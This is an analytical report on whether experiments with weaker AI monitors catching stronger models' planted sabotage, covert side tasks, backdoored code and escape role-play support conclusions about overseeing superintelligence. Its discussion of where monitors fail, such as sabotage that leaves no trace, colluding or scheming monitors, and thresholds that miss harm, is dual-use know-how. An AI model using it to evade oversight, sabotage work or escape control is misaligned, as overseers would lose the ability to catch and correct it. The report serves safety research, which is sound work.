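# Whether experiments with weak AI monitors say anything about superintelligence

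## What weak-monitor experiments test, and what is inferred from them

In AI monitoring, a person or another AI system checks an AI system's work for signs of harm. Developers rely on it because their models increasingly work as agents, which write and run code, use tools and browse the internet over many steps while nobody watches each one. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), one frontier agent now typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

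Some experiments test a harder case, in which the monitor is weaker than the model it watches, usually by about one model generation. Some of these monitors do well, but a superintelligence would outclass every monitor and every person available to check it. Whether the results support any conclusions about such a system depends on what exactly the experiments measure.

### The common design

Experimenters instruct or train a strong model to do something harmful or forbidden during ordinary work. They call it the untrusted model because they assume, for the test, that it may be working against its overseers. A weaker model, the trusted monitor, then reads the record of the work and gives it a suspicion score. Because the experimenters planted the harm, they know which records contain it and can count how many the monitor finds.

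In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, gave each agent a main task and, in some runs, a side task to complete without arousing suspicion. The six main tasks would take a person between two minutes and several hours. The nine side tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a short list to installing a software package with a known security hole. Most of the side tasks were harmless, but completing one unnoticed served as a proxy for sabotage. The monitor saw the main task and the transcript, but not the instruction for the side task, and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent was doing something other than the main task.

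"Monitorability" in METR's title refers to how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the evidence it sees. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable.

The opponent in such a test is only as good as the experimenters can make it. METR did not train its agents to conceal anything, and many of them behaved quite conspicuously. Only a small minority of the data showed skilful concealment. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) also produced misbehaviour by instruction alone in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which rated overseers and their opponents much as chess players are rated. A score from either study measures how a monitor performs against a model that is playing a role, sometimes badly.

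Experimenters accept a less capable monitor in exchange for one they can trust. A developer could have its best model check the work of another copy, but the strongest models are the ones whose loyalty is in doubt. If one of them is scheming, meaning that it pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate, a second copy may share those aims and say nothing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long account of Google DeepMind's safety plans, warns that AI monitors may themselves be misaligned and choose not to report what they see. Older and weaker models are easier to vouch for, often because they lack the ability to deceive successfully.

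Developers today can choose whether to rely on a weak monitor. If they are unhappy with it, they can try a stronger one and accept the risk that it colludes with the system it monitors. A developer monitoring a superintelligence would not have that option, because every person and every system with an established record would be far weaker than the superintelligence, and the only equally capable monitor would be another system under the same suspicion. The experiments therefore imitate a situation that nobody is in yet, and the experimenters choose how large the gap in ability is between the monitor and the system it monitors.

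### Catch rate and false alarms

A monitor flags actions whose suspicion scores exceed a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also flags more innocent ones. The catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions flagged, is meaningless without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor could catch every harmful action by flagging everything. Experimenters therefore fix the false-alarm rate first and then report the catch rate at that setting.

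Suppose a model takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor catches 80% of the harmful ones at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All actions | about 108 | about 9,892 | 10,000 |

A reviewer who checks all 108 flags finds harm in 8 of them, or about 7%. Most of the alarms are false even though the monitor is good, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by a thousand to one. If the false-alarm rate were 5% and the catch rate stayed the same, there would be about 508 flags, and fewer than 2% of them would point to real harm.

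METR used the 5% setting and chose a separate threshold for each pairing of monitor and agent, based on innocent runs in which the agent did only its main task. In one pairing the threshold was 0.12, so the monitor could flag a run it rated seven times more likely to be innocent than not. The procedure is sensible but imprecise. With 120 innocent runs, only about six determine where a 5% threshold falls, and METR reports that in the worst cases the confidence interval on a result spanned about 50 percentage points.

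METR's monitors caught an average of 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks, at high reasoning effort, when the monitors saw only its outputs and actions. They caught 80% when they could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. These are METR's corrected figures from July 2026; the post's introduction still gives a gain of over 50 points. Both percentages are averages over monitors of very different strength, so neither is the catch rate at any one capability gap, the difference in general ability between a monitor and the model it watches.

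Monitors in actual use have to raise far fewer false alarms. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them triggered on purpose by the company's own testers, and no real conversation set off the highest-level alert. At a 1% false-alarm rate, ten million runs would have produced 100,000 false flags, more than any review team could read, so a working monitor needs a much stricter threshold. A stricter threshold can't raise the catch rate and may lower it, so a catch rate measured at a 5% false-alarm rate can overstate how much a monitor would catch if it had to operate at 0.05%.

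The OpenAI numbers also don't show how much harm the monitor missed, because nobody planted harm and counted it. They record only what the monitor flagged. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but this is only a partial check, since employees can't report harm they don't notice. At present, only an experiment with planted harm can measure how much a monitor misses.

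How much protection an 80% detection rate gives depends on how often the untrusted model must get past the monitor. If a plan needs only one harmful action, it succeeds one time in five. If it needs ten, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of escaping notice, all ten escape about once in ten million attempts. Assuming independence likely understates the risk, since whatever hid the first action from the monitor will probably also hide a second one like it.

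### The two kinds of system at issue

Superintelligence here means a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. This is close to current usage. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which publishes lectures by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes agents "better than the best humans at almost everything". In an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), Christiano went further and described systems much better than humans at almost everything, which humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. That may well be right as a forecast, but including it in the definition would settle this report's question before looking at the evidence. The definition used here is therefore about ability and leaves open whether humans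 could control such a system.

Early transformative AI means the first systems able to automate much of research and the economy without being vastly beyond human ability. The closest equivalent in a developer's own planning is what Shah and colleagues call Exceptional AGI, a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A team of experts with good tools might still be able to follow what such a system was doing.

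The early and stronger systems differ in capability, but they may arrive close together. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems that automate research would speed up the development of their successors, which would then do the same. In November 2026, Christiano saw a reasonable chance of systems fitting his stronger description within a year. If that happens, a result that holds only for the early systems won't be useful for long.

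### Four claims that a result might support

People who cite a weak-monitor experiment may be using it to support any of four claims, and evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the next.

The most modest inference is that a weaker model can sometimes catch a stronger one. One clean demonstration is enough to establish this, and there are now many. They show that an inspector can be less capable than what it inspects, which was already likely, since auditors catch financiers who are cleverer than they are.

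A claim about a rate is more specific, giving the share of a particular model's harmful actions that a particular monitor catches on particular tasks, at a stated rate of false alarms. Most published results are of this type. A developer about to deploy that model on similar work can use the number more or less directly, allowing for noise and for the chance that the deployed model tries harder than the one in the test.

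Experimenters can claim a trend if they measure detection rates at several capability gaps between agent and monitor. METR compares models by time horizon. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half its attempts. When monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, agents finished their side tasks uncaught more often as the ratio of their horizon to the monitor's increased. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it aims to establish "scaling laws" for automated monitors, and Engels and colleagues fitted their own curves.

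The strongest claim is a lower bound on the monitor's catch rate that holds whatever the opponent does. Unlike the other three claims, it covers opponents that nobody has built. Experiments cannot establish such a bound because they test only a sample of opponents, so it has to come from a proof or from some physical restriction on what the untrusted model can do.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) contains a theorem that covers every monitor that reads a single record, however clever, but it sets a maximum accuracy rather than a minimum. That maximum depends on how far harmful and harmless records differ statistically. If they do not differ at all, no such monitor can do better than a coin flip. A minimum catch rate would therefore require some guarantee that harm always leaves a trace. METR similarly distinguishes sabotage that must bring about a definite state in the computer, such as a program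 gaining privileges it should not have, from misconduct that is a silent calculation or deliberate underperformance on a test. A perfect monitor could in principle always find the first kind, but the record may contain no trace of the second.

Extending these results to superintelligence requires either the bound or a trend that there is reason to think continues far beyond the observed range. Showing that a monitor can catch some stronger models is not enough, since it may catch none of the much stronger ones. A catch rate measured at only one capability gap doesn't establish a trend, because any number of curves pass through a single point.

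Shah and colleagues make a common working assumption that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult, "with the difficulty increasing as the capability gap widens". They infer this from their belief that nothing in current methods stops AI at the human level, rather than from a measurement. METR's trend is consistent with it over a modest range. If the assumption holds in general, a catch rate measured at a gap of one generation is roughly an upper limit on the rate at wider gaps, other things being equal. Poor results at a small gap would then be evidence of trouble at a large one, while good results would only leave open the possibility of success there.

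Other improvements can partly make up for a wider gap between monitor and agent. METR's monitors did 28 points better with access to GPT-5's reasoning, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports gains from letting a weak monitor think for longer about a strong agent. Estimating how much such improvements would help at an untested gap again means extrapolating a trend.

In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities will rise without large jumps relative to increases in computing power and research effort. They conclude that their approach needs to handle only the next few increases in scale, with testing along the way, rather than arbitrarily capable AI. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work.

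There are four views on how far the results extend. The most optimistic is that they apply to superintelligence, because inspecting work will remain easier than corrupting it undetected, however capable the AI that produces it. The second is that they apply through intermediate steps, a plan that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes as a chain of agents in which each supplies the evidence that its slightly stronger successor is not scheming. The third, more cautious view is that the results apply to early transformative AI, where monitoring has to work first, and should not be extended further. The most pessimistic is that they provide no information about superintelligence, because whatever would defeat the monitor there is by definition something no model in the experiments could do.

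## How wide the tested gaps are

"About one model generation" can mean the step between two numbered releases, a year of progress, or the difference between a large and a small model from the same developer. Comparing a tested gap with the gap between a superintelligence and its monitor requires a scale that covers both. The four scales researchers commonly use all stop well short of superintelligence, and they can give quite different impressions of the models they do cover.

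### Four scales for the same models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It varies enormously between models, but it does not directly measure what a model can do. Because training methods improve, a recent small model can match an older one trained with far more compute.

Elo scores measure the output instead, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Engels and colleagues used these scores as a proxy for general ability in their oversight games. Their 14 models scored from 1103, for a small model in Meta's Llama family, to 1377, for the ChatGPT-4o of early 2025, so the widest gap they could test was 274 points. Of the 91 possible pairings in which the overseer had the lower score, only eight were more than 200 points apart. The success rates in the paper's abstract are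 for a gap of 400 points, which no tested pair had.

On the same list, models of very different sizes can have similar scores. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 1192, while Alibaba's Qwen 2, with 72 billion, scored 1187. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 led the 8-billion version by 55 points, a lead at which voters should prefer the larger model about 58% of the time. An experimenter who used the smaller Llama to monitor the larger could accurately describe the gap as nearly ninefold in size or slight in votes. Engels and colleagues also concede that the scores may partly reflect how well a model pleases people.

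The other two scales rely on tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one number. METR's time horizon rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need to do them.

| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 150 | 167 |
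| METR time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | no figure |

The horizons are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by about 24 points while the horizon grew roughly sixtyfold. Epoch estimates that the best index score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so 24 points is about 20 months of progress at the current pace. Because progress adds points to the index but multiplies the horizon, the gap looks much wider when measured by horizon, and supervising GPT-5 with GPT-4 looks much harder.

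If the pace holds, a developer who uses its best model from a year ago as the trusted monitor can expect it to lag the newest one by 14 to 15 index points. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra was slightly wider, at 17 points in 13 months. Over a year, the newest model's time horizon would grow to about 17 times the monitor's if horizons double every 89 days, as METR reported in January 2026, or about 8 times if they double roughly every four months, as later estimates suggest. A two-year-old monitor would lag by 28 to 30 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

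Superintelligence has no known position on any of these scales. Nobody knows how much compute it would take. Elo scores measure only the differences between players, so a system has no score until it has played, and voters can't reliably pick the better of two answers that are both beyond them. At its current pace the Epoch index would pass 200 in a little over two years, but we can't infer from the index what a system at 200 could do. METR's scale has the most obvious limit, because a task that no person can complete has no length in human hours. METR already considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

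A tested gap of 15 index points, or 274 Elo points, can't be expressed as a fraction of the distance to superintelligence, and could be a tenth of that distance or a thousandth.

### Widening the gap from below

Experimenters can't obtain a model far stronger than people, but they can pick a supervisor far weaker than today's models. A team at OpenAI did this in 2023 (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2024). They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. If the student only copied the supervisor, it would perform no better.

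This is training rather than monitoring, so it yields no catch rate. It bears on monitoring because the student could become the monitor. Burns and colleagues would want to draw out a superhuman model's abilities, such as judging whether an action endangers people and whether code is safe to run. If weak labels were enough to draw out these abilities, overseers would have a monitor as capable as the system under review.

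The hope depends on the student already having most of the abilities it needs, so that the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that this can happen in a simple mathematical model of two-layer networks. Their student learns the easy, task-specific part of a problem from its teacher and retains the hard part, which the teacher could not have learned, from its own earlier training.

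Burns and colleagues measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct answers. With a supervisor score of 60% and a ceiling of 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the team changed the training objective to reward the student for confident answers, even when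 they contradicted the supervisor.

Students did much worse at reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train their models to behave well. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much weaker. Of the three kinds of task in the study, this is the closest to what an overseer of a superhuman system would need. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain training on human-level supervision would not be enough to align superhuman models.

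Their paper also describes how the experiment differs from people supervising a superhuman model. One difference is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a model trained on human labels may simply learn to give the answers a human would give, including the wrong ones. The students in the experiment were poor at imitating their supervisors, and larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, which may have inflated the results.

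The team tested this by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student could imitate the supervisor just by repeating it. Average recovery fell from around 20% to almost nothing with ordinary training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence method. If a superhuman model can predict its overseers as easily as these students could read the answer, the encouraging figures from the language tasks provide little evidence about it.

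GPT-4 had also probably seen many of the tasks, or similar ones, in its training text, whereas a superhuman model's most important abilities might never have appeared in any text and could be harder to bring out. To check whether prior exposure alone explained the results, the team used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise image models that had never trained on labelled pictures. These students still recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap, so prior exposure is not the whole explanation.

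The plan behind the work also assumes that the strong model has no long-term goals when training begins and isn't deceiving anyone. Monitoring experiments start from the opposite assumption. A student that recovers 80% of the gap when it has no reason to hide anything provides no evidence about a student that has such a reason. Burns and colleagues also suppose that the first models able to automate alignment research will be moderately superhuman, so supervision might have to bridge at most about four orders of magnitude of effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. Their tests covered seven, but Burns and colleagues were aiming at these early models and meant to leave much stronger ones to research that the early models would do.

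### How recovery changes with the gap

Later studies mostly find that students do better with supervisors closer to them in capability. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to pick the more harmless of two answers. Each student was more accurate when its supervisor was more capable. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for chat assistants. A 7-billion-parameter student gained more from a supervisor of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters.

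Neither result shows that the gap itself causes the damage. With the same student, narrowing the gap requires a better supervisor, and better labels would help even if the gap didn't matter. Yao and colleagues' theory has the same feature. They prove that the amount of disagreement between student and supervisor limits how far their errors can differ. A student that closely imitates its supervisor therefore stays near the supervisor's level, whatever its own ability.

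The more relevant test keeps the supervisor the same and makes the student stronger, because human overseers will stay roughly as they are while AI systems improve. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the results of this test depended on the task. Stronger students recovered a larger share of the gap on language tasks but a smaller share on chess puzzles, where recovery was close to zero with the weakest supervisors. In reward modelling, recovery was poor throughout.

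The share of the gap recovered can also mislead as the student gets stronger. In the image experiment, AlexNet, the weak supervisor, classified 56.6% of pictures correctly. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The stronger student was more accurate but recovered only 42% of the gap, compared with 58% for the weaker student. Supervision failed to bring out nearly 11 percentage points of the stronger student's ability, compared with 3 for the weaker one. An overseer who wants the best available judge would still choose the stronger student, but one who wants to keep up with an untrusted model of that strength should worry about the 11-point shortfall.

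Some newer experiments find that weak supervision can make a strong model worse. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* started from models that already worked as chat assistants. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 35.2 on the paper's two chat benchmarks before further training. After training on the outputs of a 3-billion-parameter model, it averaged 23.4, close to the smaller model's 22.8. With the confidence method from the OpenAI study, it averaged 25.3. The paper's own method, which favours responses that the small model came to prefer through its alignment training, raised the average to 52.7. So, with the same two models, the training method can determine whether weak supervision helps or harms.

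*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) used smaller models as teachers during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The smaller teachers improved the students' accuracy on later tasks and their predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text. But with every smaller teacher, the same training made the largest student, with 8 billion parameters, worse at predicting text like its training data, a harm that checking only the later tasks would have missed.

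The amount of supervision also matters, because a student that keeps fitting weak labels will, given enough of them, reproduce the supervisor's errors. In Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling experiments, accuracy usually kept rising throughout training when the gap between the two models was small, but when the gap was large it often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the examples once. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which a moderate number of labels works best, and cites large-scale experiments in which adding more labels eventually eliminated the gain, even between models of very different capacity. The recovery measured at a given gap therefore depends partly on when the experimenters stopped training.

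Supervisors of equal accuracy can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of mistake. The student could average out random errors, but it soon copied errors that followed an easily learned pattern, such as always mislabelling the longest questions. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a version of this for linear models, in which predictions are weighted sums of the inputs. In one of its examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The sets differ only in whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors, which it must be able to do to learn them.

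*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looked for a similar effect in language models. It paired supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with students of 7 to 9 billion and tested whether the similarity of the two models before training predicted how much the student would gain. Li and Cai cite this line of work as evidence that gains depend on what the supervisor knows that the student doesn't, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. The gap in general ability between two models doesn't measure this difference in knowledge.

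### Whether a small model can stand in for a person

Experiments can widen the gap by using a much weaker supervisor, but this replaces a competent person with a model that may lack basic skills. If a very small model misses a flaw in a large model's program, it may be because the large model is much more capable, or because the small model can't follow any program of that length. A professional programmer might be just as far behind a superhuman system on some scale and still be able to read the code it writes.

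Engels and colleagues include this possibility in their model of oversight games. Below some minimum, differences in general ability don't affect a player's skill at a game, as with toddlers at chess. Weakening a monitor that is already below that minimum has no effect, but strengthening its opponent may. For such a monitor, the two ways of widening the gap are therefore not interchangeable.

Above the minimum, an equal gap in general ability can still have unequal effects. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds two points to an attacker's skill at a game but only one to a monitor's. Score both skills as zero at the same starting level of general ability, and suppose the attacker stays 100 points of general ability ahead. When the monitor is at the starting level, it trails by 200 points at the game. After both gain 300 points of general ability, it trails by 500. Engels and colleagues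 found that the attacker's skill rose faster with general ability when the game was to hide a flaw in code. In their debate game, the overseer's skill rose faster, so the same gap would become easier for the overseer to manage as both sides improved. Results from two weak models may therefore overstate or understate how hard it would be for a person to oversee a superintelligence, even if the gaps were equal.

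People understand far more than a GPT-2-level supervisor does, which should make human supervision work better than the experiments suggest. But a model trained on human writing can probably predict people's mistakes far better than GPT-4 could predict GPT-2's, and that should make human supervision work worse. We can't tell which effect is larger by measuring general ability.

Burns and colleagues propose having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest current models to check directly whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors. They also suggest having adults label examples outside their own expertise. Either experiment would keep a human overseer and a wide gap while testing the assumption that a small model can stand in for a person. Neither would test a student that had reasons to deceive its supervisor.

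## Extending a fitted curve of monitoring success to wider gaps

Engels and colleagues could test gaps of up to 274 Elo points in their oversight games. To estimate monitoring success at wider gaps, they had to fit a curve to their results and extend it. They describe each step, so readers can separate what they measured from what they assumed about the curve's shape.

### From games to ratings

Each game has an overseer, which represents the trusted monitor, and an opponent, which represents the untrusted model. One of them always wins. The team had each of the 14 models play overseer against all 14 as opponents, many times per pairing, and recorded how often the overseer won, which gave 196 win rates.

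They then summarised the table as a set of ratings. Each model has one rating as an overseer, E_G, and a separate one as an opponent, E_H, since a model may be better at spotting deception than at deceiving. The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings:

p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 400 points above its opponent wins about 91% of games, or odds of ten to one, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9%. A fitting program finds the 28 ratings that best match the observed win rates.

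The formula uses a single rating per role, so it gives an overseer the same chance against two equally rated opponents, even if the overseer has a blind spot for one of them. An overseer can also win these games without catching anything. In the code game, it wins if it flags the sabotaged program or if the opponent fails to produce working sabotage. Flagging clean code carries no penalty, so an overseer that flagged everything would do very well. The success rates below are therefore not catch rates at a stated rate of false alarms.

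### A floor, a slope and a ceiling

The team next linked skill at a game to general ability, which they measured with Chatbot Arena scores. They assumed the link has three stretches. Below g₁, the minimum ability needed to play, the task rating stays at a floor. Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, it rises in a straight line. Above g₂, more general ability doesn't improve play, so the rating stays at a ceiling.

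| General ability g | Task rating |
|---|---|
| g₁ or lower | floor |
| between g₁ and g₂ | floor + α × (g − g₁) |
| g₂ or higher | ceiling |

The slope α is the number of task points that a player gains for each extra point of general ability.

Engels and colleagues checked this shape on a game called Counting-to-21. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, which often broke the rules. Among stronger models, ratings rose roughly in a straight line with general ability, then levelled off once the programs played perfectly. The team attributed a few outliers to flaws in the Arena scores.

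So the three-part shape does occur. But we would know that Counting-to-21 has a ceiling even without the experiment, because the game has a perfect strategy. A researcher who had tested only models of middling ability would have seen a rising line and no sign in the results of where it would level off.

This matters for how the team chose curves for the more realistic games. They compared four shapes: a straight line, a line with a floor, a line with a ceiling, and a line with both. To pick one, they used the Akaike information criterion, a standard score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity:

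AIC = 2(k − ln L)

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. The criterion selects the shape with the lowest score. A straight line has two parameters and a line with a ceiling has three. If the ceiling lies above the strongest model tested, both shapes fit the data equally well, and the extra parameter raises the score of the line with a ceiling by 2, so the criterion selects the straight line. That is a sensible way to describe data, but it means that a straight-line fit is no evidence against a ceiling above the tested range.

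### Slopes in the four games

In Mafia, five villagers, who play the role of overseers, try to identify the one Mafia member among them through discussion and votes, while the Mafia member eliminates a villager each night. Ratings for both roles rose roughly linearly with general ability, and the villagers' ratings rose faster. The team tested only this configuration, and they warn that having several Mafia members work together, or villagers of mixed ability, could change the slopes.

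In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge, the overseer, decides who is right. The judge can't see the text the answer is based on. The team took 20 questions from each of four datasets. On TruthfulQA, more capable judges did better, but the debaters' ability made almost no difference. Results were similar on two other datasets, though noisier on one. On the fourth, BoolQ, the ratings of both roles were mostly flat across ability levels.

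In Backdoor Code, an opponent model tries to sabotage a program so that the program still passes its ordinary tests, and an overseer tries to detect the sabotage. The team used 225 competition-level programming problems and took a majority vote of five overseer judgments. The sabotage was hard to produce, and even the strongest opponents did not win much more than half their games against the weakest overseers. But the opponents' ratings rose steeply with general ability, while the overseers' ratings barely rose. In a forum post about the work, Engels and colleagues point out that if neither trend levels off soon, a future model could be better at this sabotage than at detecting it.

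Wargames is a role-play in which an AI at a fictional company tries to escape and a monitor tries to stop it. In each of five rounds, both submit five planned actions to a narrator, a third model that decides what happens and, at the end, whether the AI escaped. The team ran 50 games per pair and excluded Claude 3.5 Haiku because it kept refusing to play. The monitors' ratings rose with general ability. The paper describes the escaping AIs' ratings as mostly constant, but the forum post says they rose more slowly than the monitors'.

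| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster than the opponent's | rises |
| Debate (TruthfulQA) | rises | roughly flat |
| Backdoor Code | nearly flat | rises steeply |
| Wargames | rises | flat or slowly rising |

Engels and colleagues regard the pattern in Debate as the most promising, because overseers do better as they become more capable and opponents don't. The overseer's slope is useful to a developer who can find a more capable model to trust as the overseer. If the overseer is a person, whose ability stays roughly the same, only the opponent's slope matters.

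### Two curves that fit the same data

Suppose a monitor stays the same while its opponents improve. Against an opponent of equal general ability, it leads by 200 task points. Opponents gain one task point for every point of general ability they gain. When the gap in general ability is 100 points, the monitor leads by 100 task points and wins 64% of the time. At a gap of 300, it trails by 100 and wins 36%. At a gap of 1,000, it trails by 800 and wins 1%.

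If the opponents' skill instead levels off at a gap of 300, the monitor never trails by more than 100 points, so it wins 36% of the time at every wider gap.

| Gap in general ability | Monitor's success, no ceiling | Monitor's success, ceiling at 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 100 | 64% | 64% |
| 300 | 36% | 36% |
| 400 | 24% | 36% |
| 600 | 9% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 36% |

Nobody could tell these curves apart using data that stop at 300, because both have the same slope up to that point. More games would only measure that slope more precisely. Someone who thought the two curves equally likely before the experiment should still think so afterwards, however large the experiment was.

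Testing a somewhat wider gap would help tell the curves apart. At a gap of 400, they differ by 12 percentage points. Luck typically shifts a win rate over 50 games by 6 or 7 points, so one pairing would give only a weak indication. At a gap of 600, 50 games would nearly always be enough to distinguish them. Developers can run such tests as stronger models appear, but each result only extends the data to a wider gap, and there could still be a ceiling beyond it.

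The difference between 36% and 1% is larger than it may look. If we treat these success rates as catch rates and return to the plan of ten harmful actions with independent chances of escaping notice, the whole plan goes unnoticed about 1% of the time at a catch rate of 36%, and about 90% of the time at 1%. A mediocre monitor could therefore be quite valuable if it never got worse, but it would soon provide almost no protection if it kept getting worse.

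For a superintelligence, then, the prediction depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. The experiment provides the starting lead and the slope, which are the same in both columns of the table. Whether the monitor still works at a gap of 1,000 depends on the ceiling, and the experiment provides no information about that. We would need to know how high the ceiling is, as well as whether there is one. If the opponents' skill levelled off at 900 instead of 300, the monitor would win about 2% of the time from then on.

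Engels and colleagues extend their fitted lines to project how chains of overseers would perform, and they assume that no rating levels off. This assumption is cautious for the opponent but optimistic for the overseer, because it means that a more capable overseer is always better at the game.

### What would justify assuming a ceiling

The clearest justification is a proof that some way of playing can't be improved on. Such proofs exist for counting-to-21 and for noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. They require a complete list of the legal moves and a fixed rule for who wins. No such list exists for an agent that writes code and uses the internet, and a more capable agent may find options that its overseers didn't know about.

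A developer could restrict an untrusted model to choosing from ten prewritten replies. A person could inspect all ten, and a more intelligent model would have the same ten options. The model could still choose the worst reply at the worst moment, but its overseers would know the limits of what it could do. But the restriction also limits how much useful work the model can do, and the reason for building a superintelligence would be to get work that people could not have written out beforehand.

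Understanding why opponents improve might also give us reason to expect a ceiling. In Backdoor Code, Engels and colleagues found that stronger models won more often because they more often produced sabotage that worked. Working sabotage from a stronger model was no more likely to get past a given overseer. Gains from producing working sabotage more often must end once a model does so every time.

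Suppose a model produces working sabotage in 40% of attempts and the overseer misses half of it, so the model wins 20% of the time. A stronger model that produces working sabotage in 80% of attempts wins 40% of the time, a gain of about 170 task points. Extending the line by another 170 points gives a win rate of 64%. But if the overseer still misses half of the working sabotage, no model can win more than 50% of the time.

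That is a better reason to expect a ceiling than a flat patch in the data would be, because it comes from a known mechanism. The ceiling still depends on the overseer continuing to miss only half. Engels and colleagues say that most of the successful sabotage in their tests was simple and would have been obvious to human reviewers, and that every program fitted in a single file. Nobody has shown that the miss rate would stay the same if models could hide sabotage in a large, complicated codebase.

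*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) offers a different type of guarantee. Its system works without a prediction of how capable the opponent is. A strong agent proposes several actions and scores each one for usefulness. Weaker overseers score the same actions, along with a safe fallback such as doing nothing. The more the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for the fallback, the larger the action's penalty. The system multiplies the penalty by a caution setting, λ, subtracts the result from the usefulness score and carries out the action with the highest total.

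After each action, the system checks whether harm occurred and adjusts its caution:

new λ = λ + η × (harm − target)

Harm is scored from 0 to 1, the target is the average level of harm that the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With a target of 5% and η at 0.1, an action that causes full harm raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one fully harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that average harm eventually settles at or below the target, even if an adversary picks the situations that the agent faces. In their coding experiment, weak overseers kept a stronger, deliberately hostile agent close to the target rate.

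Such a guarantee could serve as the upper bound that the monitoring experiments lack, but it depends on two conditions. First, the system has to observe the harm after each action. If a superintelligence caused harm that nobody noticed, the system would record a zero and become less cautious. Second, the overseers have to score harmful actions differently from the fallback, because raising λ doesn't make an action with no penalty less attractive. Meeting both conditions for a superintelligence would require solving much of the monitoring problem. Even then, the guarantee limits only an average, so it permits occasional harm, and one sufficiently bad action could leave no chance to recover.

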